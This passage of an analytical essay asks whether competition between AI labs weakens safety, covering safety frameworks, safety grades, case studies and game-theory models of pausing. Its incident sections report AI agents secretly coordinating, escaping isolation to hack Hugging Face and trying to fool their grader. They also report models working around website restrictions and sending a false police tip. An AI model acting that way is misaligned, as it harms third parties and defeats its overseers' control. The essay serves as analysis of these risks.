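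Both cases are good evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. However, a company that keeps a model from most customers gives up sales but doesn't necessarily slow down, because it can still use the model for its own research and go on training the next one.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies are supposed to decide in advance, in their safety frameworks, what they will do if a test goes badly. Several now make some of these promises conditional on what their competitors do.

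The idea goes back to the first framework, Anthropic's 2023 policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the second version broadened this exception. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

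OpenAI adopted a more prominent clause in April 2025. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it considers what to do if another company releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

- The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
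- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support this claim.

The clause also applies to the most dangerous models, which OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI otherwise promises to stop developing such a model until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the race to the bottom was speeding up. It also reports that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above "low". OpenAI now limits the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. This explanation doesn't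 involve rivals.

Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026. It had described its policy as a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this wording and moved many of the stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three commitments depend on competitors:

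- If Anthropic has a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
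- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments don't cover the situation the race is most likely to produce, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The condition in the second commitment is also hard to meet because it applies to "every" competitor. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time.

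Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in its safety policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rules because of what it expected rivals to do.

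Anthropic had reasons besides competition for changing its policy. It had found that its danger thresholds were too vague to tell when a model had crossed one, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic might therefore have had to stop for a long time even if its rivals had been careful.

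Google DeepMind and Meta have put the comparison with rivals in less conspicuous places:

- Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it counts rivals' models when deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release. If other public models are similarly capable and poorly guarded, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage contains no requirement to announce that rivals influenced the decision, or to stay safer than they are.
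- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares each new model with similar ones from other companies, and allows Meta to reconsider its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". In one respect this version is stricter than the last. Meta used to ask whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally capable rival model could have counted in its favour. It now asks whether the model would contribute substantially.

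### Why these clauses could unravel together

The case for such clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. If a rival has released an equally capable model that will help anyone build a weapon, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards then protect few people but still annoy legitimate customers, some of whom may move to the rival.

The reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from the AI itself. If a rival has a model that might escape human control, it is no less dangerous for OpenAI to build another. Google DeepMind partly recognises this. It doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for releasing AI that can do advanced AI research, although it still compares its own security with its rivals' security.

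Even for misuse, decisions that look harmless separately can add up. Suppose one careless company creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and four careful companies add almost nothing. Each careful company calculates that relaxing its safeguards would add only 1 percent, which seems small next to the existing danger. If all four do it, the total rises to about 13.5 percent, which makes the next relaxation look even smaller by comparison. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI considered how other companies would respond to its decision.

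The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and Anthropic's promise had included an exception from the start, so it is hard to say which company retreated first.

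Conditional promises could also raise standards. If every company promises to be strict when the others are, they can all be strict, but they can also all be lax without breaking a promise. The outcome depends partly on what a company does when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals fell short. The new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so they will often keep the safeguards they began with, which in Anthropic's case are now weaker.

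Williams and Freund still came to view the change fairly positively. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, together with the new policy's regular public reports on risk. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

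Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there objected that nobody would take a company's statement that it will delay a model "if needed" to mean only if other companies delay too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change mainly as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. An earlier essay, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company in May 2025 for changing its rules just before releasing its first model to need stronger safeguards.

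Karnofsky explains why the old promise was unwise, but his defence also makes the new promises less valuable. A safety rule is meant to hold when it becomes hard to keep. If a company revises the rule before that point, its rivals have little reason to rely on the replacement, and commitments that depend on rivals need that trust.

### What departing safety staff said

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned days after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

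Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities but did not blame them on a rival. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his departure in January 2025, did blame the race. He argued that even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would have to speed up if others cut corners to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the Financial Times that companies were under great pressure to race one another and that no regulation required them to tell the public about alarming capabilities. Coxon said much the same when he left Anthropic in 2026.

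These people had seen the company's safety work from inside, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of its staff. Some gave up a good deal to speak. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

Leike went to Anthropic, which had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI by 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. These hires probably made Anthropic more careful, but they left OpenAI with fewer people who would object to a rushed release.

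### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed evidence collected up to early June. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in two of the six categories. "Existential safety" covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

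| | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies that had been graded before, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

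The grades average the opinions of expert reviewers, who relied mostly on what the companies chose to publish. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development and may tend to choose strict reviewers. Small changes between editions therefore don't mean much, and the index can't show whether competition caused them.

The gap between the leaders and the rest is harder to dismiss. The three companies usually at the front have the best grades, while most of the companies trying to catch up have very poor ones. Emery and colleagues' model predicts this, because teams that are behind in the model take fewer precautions. Money could also explain the gap, since a smaller company may not be able to afford a large safety team. But xAI has had plenty of money, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

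### Lobbying against outside audits

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talented people out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

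OpenAI has continued to resist compulsory audits, including in Massachusetts, as the New York legislator Alex Bores complained. Axios' account of the complaint doesn't give OpenAI's reasons, and Bores is in conflict with the industry himself, since Leading the Future, the political fund that Brockman helped to launch, made him one of its first targets. But the Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI took positions on legislation that didn't match their leaders' public statements about safety. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

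A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular audit bill, such as a badly drafted test or conflicting state rules, but OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with its own framework. In that framework, OpenAI promises to relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival's are weaker. Anthropic promises to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that their safeguards are good. Neither company can easily inspect a competitor's unreleased models, and compulsory audits would be one of the few ways to get that evidence. Without it, the companies must guess how careful their rivals are.

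## Have accidents followed from the race?

To show that racing caused an accident, an investigator needs evidence that the company knew or should have known about the hazard, that it skipped or shortened a safeguard, and that it did so because of a rival. The last is the hardest to show, because companies without competitors can also be careless or set foolish deadlines. An email in which a manager explains the decision is therefore much stronger evidence than the fact that the company had competitors.

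### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, for its search engine Bing. Within days, early users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, insisted that the year was still 2022, or made threats. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft concluded that very long conversations confused the model and, ten days after the announcement, limited users to five questions per conversation.

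Microsoft had some warning, because in November 2022 a user complained on one of its support forums that a test version of the chatbot was rude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that year, and that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft rarely seemed to slow anything down. Microsoft disputed his account of the tests at the time, and Sherwood News noted that the tests were his only specific complaint.

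The evidence about rivals is better. In the week of the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In April 2023 the New York Times reported an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that the difference might be a matter of weeks. The email was about AI products in general, so it shows how people at Microsoft were thinking, but not why the company released this chatbot without a limit on conversations.

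Microsoft also wanted to test the chatbot with the public, a reason for releasing early that did not depend on Google. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes what Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said that February: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." But Microsoft could have tested the chatbot with the public and still started with short conversations. The race probably contributed to this failure, which embarrassed Microsoft and upset some users but did little lasting harm.

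### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but without being told to, many of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

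*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that took part in the exchange, roughly 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program they thought would mark their work.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. Amodei thinks a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage.

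OpenAI missed several warnings:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. It repaired the service and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not know about the message board.

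OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it also ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers. It had not switched on the monitors that read the models' written reasoning either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

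There was a good reason to remove some of the protections, since a company that wants to know the worst a model can do has to let it try. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, because staff can watch an agent without making it less capable.

OpenAI had warnings and did not use safeguards that would probably have helped. It is much less clear that competition was the reason. OpenAI's account mentions neither competitors nor deadlines as a cause. The best evidence of hurry comes from a New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on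 time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

The executives' reply is good evidence of pressure from a release schedule, but it doesn't show that the pressure came from rivals, because OpenAI also had customers waiting and investors to satisfy. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, although the tests also included a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

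Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its rivals than strengthening its own systems. His comment appears in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation. Saxe was judging the company's general priorities and did not cite a decision that a rival had influenced. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, but acknowledged that it needs to improve faster.

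The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, cannot settle the question. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, after the company had missed the early warnings. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so better evidence about the executives' reasons may still appear.

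A company with no competitors could have made many of the same mistakes. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Two of its mistakes were that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating during training without realising it, and that it had set them 198 test tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

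Competition is a more plausible explanation for the missing monitors, because monitoring takes computing power and staff time. OpenAI writes that the work it did after the incident, including a pause in some training, came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that fears being overtaken has more reason to avoid such delays than a monopolist. But this is an inference about incentives, and nobody has published a document showing that OpenAI left the monitors off for that reason.

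### Anthropic's models on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It had found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday use inside the company. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

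In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to notice and report the tip than about the tip itself, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic could have foreseen that a model with live internet access might do something to a real website, and cutting off the access was an obvious safeguard. But no published evidence shows that competition with a rival contributed to the oversight. The police case counts slightly against that explanation, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had been selling since October 2025, so there was no launch to rush. Competition may have kept engineers busy with other work, but critics could say that about almost any oversight at any company.

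### Looking for the effect across many projects

Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments. This does not establish that the race was responsible. All these companies are in the race, but they also train their models in similar ways, and there is no frontier company outside the race to compare them with.

Even a strong effect of racing could be impossible to see in individual accidents. Suppose a developer without rivals would have ten accidents in a decade, and the same developer in a race would have fifteen. Racing would then cause a third of the accidents, but an investigator who examined any one of the fifteen might find only a missed alert and a badly designed test. To detect the effect, researchers need to compare many similar projects that face different amounts of competition. Some other fields have such projects, but AI does not.

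### Racing to publish protein structures

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found such a field in structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, they study researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

The archive lets Hill and Stein measure how long a team worked, how good its work was and how many competitors it had, all of which are usually hard to observe. It records when the team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also contains objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the structure fits data the team set aside as a check. Several teams often work on the same protein, so Hill and Stein can count the competitors.

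The researchers used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would receive. They could not simply compare crowded projects with uncrowded ones, because a protein might attract many teams for reasons that also affect quality. Proteins with more potential attracted more competition, and teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality.

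An obvious alternative explanation is that important proteins are harder to work with. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at structural genomics groups, large programmes set up to solve many structures, whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty explained everything, these groups should have shown the same fall in quality on important proteins. The pattern was weaker among them, for both speed and quality, which suggests that the race caused part of it. The comparison is imperfect, since the groups may also have chosen different proteins or worked in a more standardised way.

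In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

Being first brought only a moderate advantage. In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and they received 20 percent fewer citations. Scientists in the field expected a larger penalty. So people will apparently hurry for a moderate reward, especially if they overestimate it. The same may be true of AI companies, whose leads have been short.

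The study is better evidence that competition makes people stop work too early than it is for any claim about disasters. A poor protein structure wastes money, but another team can redo it. An AI accident may do irreversible harm, which should make companies more careful than biologists are. But a poor structure stays in a public archive under the biologist's name, where anyone can check it, while outsiders can rarely check an AI company's internal tests.

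### Customers who want a lenient inspector

Competition can also lower standards without a race to be first. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied private garages in New York State that test whether cars meet pollution limits. The driver pays for the test and usually wants to pass, but other people breathe the car's exhaust.

Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages, Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. Those garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, so honest inspections put more of their business at risk. The state restricted what garages could charge, which limited competition on price, but they could still attract customers by being lenient. Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so the study shows only an association,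 but the lost customers make competition a convincing explanation for the higher pass rates.

An AI company can likewise lose customers who find its safeguards annoying, though not by guarding against faults that would hurt the customers themselves. The closest parallel to the garages is the outside evaluators that AI companies have begun to invite in. If a company can choose among several evaluators and pays the one it chooses, the evaluators will have the same incentive as the garages. METR removes part of the problem by not taking payment for assessments such as the one at OpenAI, but a company that dislikes strict findings could still invite someone else next time. Compulsory audits would not fix this by themselves, since New York's emissions tests were compulsory too. Someone other than the company would have to choose the auditor or check the auditor's work.

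### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the aircraft's development and published its final report in September 2020. Its findings come closer to showing that racing caused an accident than anything yet published about AI.

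Boeing knew about the hazard. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still went ahead with a design that relied on one sensor at a time, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The committee also concluded that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, Airbus's more fuel-efficient version of its rival aircraft. Boeing tried to cut costs and keep to its schedule. It also wanted to assure airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. Drawing attention to MCAS would have put that assurance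 at risk. So competition gave Boeing a reason to leave out a particular safeguard as well as a reason to hurry.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which assessed the whole programme, including the regulator. Indonesian investigators, who examined the first crash, concentrated on the design, the missing information, maintenance and the crew's actions. They did not try to determine how much Airbus had influenced Boeing's choices. A company with no competitor might also have relied on one sensor to save money, but it would have had less reason to fear telling its customers that pilots needed more training.

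Boeing and Airbus each had only one serious rival, so a race can be dangerous with only two competitors. The case also shows that the risk of enormous losses does not always make a company careful. The US regulator grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than extra pilot training would have. The regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Frontier AI companies rely on their own staff even more, since no agency has to certify a model as safe before they use it internally.

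But aviation also gives reason to doubt that competition must lead to accidents. Aircraft makers and airlines have competed hard for decades while flying has become much safer. They share certification rules and independent crash investigators, and they learn from one another's failures. When an aircraft crashes, regulators can ground every other aircraft of the same type before the fault kills more people. This works for accidents that destroy one aeroplane at a time, but it would help much less against an AI accident that was already out of control when investigators found the cause.

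## Can a company slow down without handing the lead to a rival?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which tries to explain why two companies might keep going when both would rather stop.

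### Two companies that would rather stop together

In this model, two companies develop AI until each decides to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. Development can also cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced technology, so it continues as long as either company advances the frontier.

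Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 5 percent. If that month carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, the company continues regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is 8 percent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers, and the rival would still expose both of them to the risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the company would continue even if its rival stopped.

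If two rival companies can each see immediately when the other stops, they stop together. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and prefer to stop too, so neither continues past the point where the danger outweighs the gain. Competition still takes them further than one company would go alone. With one set of the paper's numbers, two close rivals continue until the danger is nearly twice the level at which a company without a serious rival would stop.

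### Late news and distrust

AI companies can't see into one another's data centres, so if one stops, its rival may not find out for some time. Meanwhile, the
company's technology stands still as the rival's improves, and the danger continues.

The table shows what each outcome is worth to a company in the paper's main example, measured in years of current profit. The values come from the paper's formulas, with its units of time treated as years. In the example, news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, and continued development has a 63 percent chance each year of causing a disaster.

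| Outcome | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the company stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The company stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Neither company ever stops | 1.2 |
| The company stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Both companies would much rather stop together than race, but a company that stops alone does slightly worse than if it had kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask what happens if each company suspects that the other might be irrational and never stop, whatever it sees. (A company that simply didn't believe in the danger would behave in the same way.) They find three levels of trust, and the percentages here follow from the values in the table:

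- **Low trust.** If each company thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
- **Medium trust.** Between about 9 and 17 percent, the companies might stop together or race for ever. Each would stop at an agreed moment if it expected the other to do the same, but neither would go first.
- **High trust.** Above about 17 percent, it is worth going first if the rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational companies could still race for ever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. If each puts the chance that the other is rational at 50 percent, the probability is at most about 4 percent.

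These thresholds are low only because the assumed danger is so high. If the chance of disaster were 45 percent a year instead of 63, the companies would need about 38 percent trust to keep a race from being inevitable. Below about 39 percent a year, they would keep racing even if they trusted each other completely, because in the model they care only about profits, which are growing fast. Real executives presumably also care about their own survival. Fudenberg and Koh point out in their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that companies would slow down more readily if they counted the harm to everyone else.

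Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always make it easier for companies to stop. A company that will soon find out loses little by waiting for proof, but if both companies wait, neither stops. In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. They can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, but they always race if it takes between 7 and 28 months. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again because a company that stops first doesn't have to wait long for its rival to follow.

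This is a reason to want very fast checks on whether a company has stopped. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably confirm a halt in training within days, but rivals would benefit only if Anthropic let METR tell them.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing AI systems remain dangerous, a company gains less by stopping, because stopping prevents only the added danger from stronger ones. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant danger then wouldn't stop the race, because companies that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

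### Giving safety research time to catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that companies can pause and restart AI development, and that safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI can at full speed. In this model, disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is beyond what safety research can handle. Companies can therefore choose pacing, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

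Suppose two companies' profits would each grow by 20 percent a year if they raced side by side, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. If both slowed to that pace, they would give up 10 percentage points of growth a year, so slowing down is better for both if racing carries an average risk of more than about 10 percent a year. If safety research could keep up with 80 percent of full speed, the threshold would fall to 4 percent.

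Faster safety research therefore makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because each still wants to be ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development, two companies may race if the danger is low enough.

When pacing works, the leader advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower moves at full speed. So the leader can pause even though its rival doesn't, as long as it is willing to give up some or all of its lead. It doesn't have to fall behind, because it can start again when the rival catches up.

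To slow down without losing its lead, a company has to know when a rival is catching up. If a company can hide a stronger model for a while, it can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to cheat on an agreement to slow down. Frontier companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell, and each is unsure how strong the others' unreleased models are.

### What one company can achieve alone

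Gan estimates how much good one company does by slowing down while its rivals remain free to race. Gan starts with three companies that each spend half their compute on making models stronger and each have a one-in-three chance of winning the main commercial prize. One of them then cuts its research. The last column compares the resulting fall in the risk of catastrophe with the fall if all three had to make the same cut. The company's chance of winning comes from Gan's formula for the contest.

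| Compute the company spends on research | What each rival then spends | Company's chance of winning the prize | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | about 19% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | about 14% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | about 1% | 27% |

The rivals slow down a little because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were a smaller part of a company's value, they might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up instead.

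Gan concludes, correctly, that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but 27 to 30 percent is close to the third that one company out of three might hope to achieve. The bigger problem is that a company gives up almost any chance of leading if it nearly stops its research, and the danger from its rivals remains.

The companies in Gan's model also choose their research spending once and keep to it, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models can, which is why stopping first sometimes works there. Which description is more realistic depends on whether real companies respond to one another's pauses, and there were no pauses to observe until 2026.

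### The pauses and delays of 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the pace of AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

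OpenAI paused some training that month because of the Hugging Face break-in, which it said significantly set back its research. It still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so it remained in the race despite the pause.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education system but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

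OpenAI made both pauses after something had gone wrong, but no incident preceded the delay that Amodei announced at Anthropic on 30 November. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). It was in a good position to wait, since Artificial Analysis had just ranked its newest model first.

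Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also said Anthropic would delay further if necessary.

Outsiders had no way to check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground.

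Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders punish a company for a short delay.

### How much time did this buy?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while pretraining is delayed, and these have recently contributed more to progress than larger training runs.

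Amodei's six weeks is how late the training run starts, while Lifland's two to three days is how much later the world reaches a dangerous level of AI. If Lifland is right, the delay used up very little of Anthropic's lead but also gained the world very little time. It may still be worthwhile for security, since six weeks of work on protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if it doesn't slow progress.

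Anthropic's other measure may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend it. The AI Futures Project estimates these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
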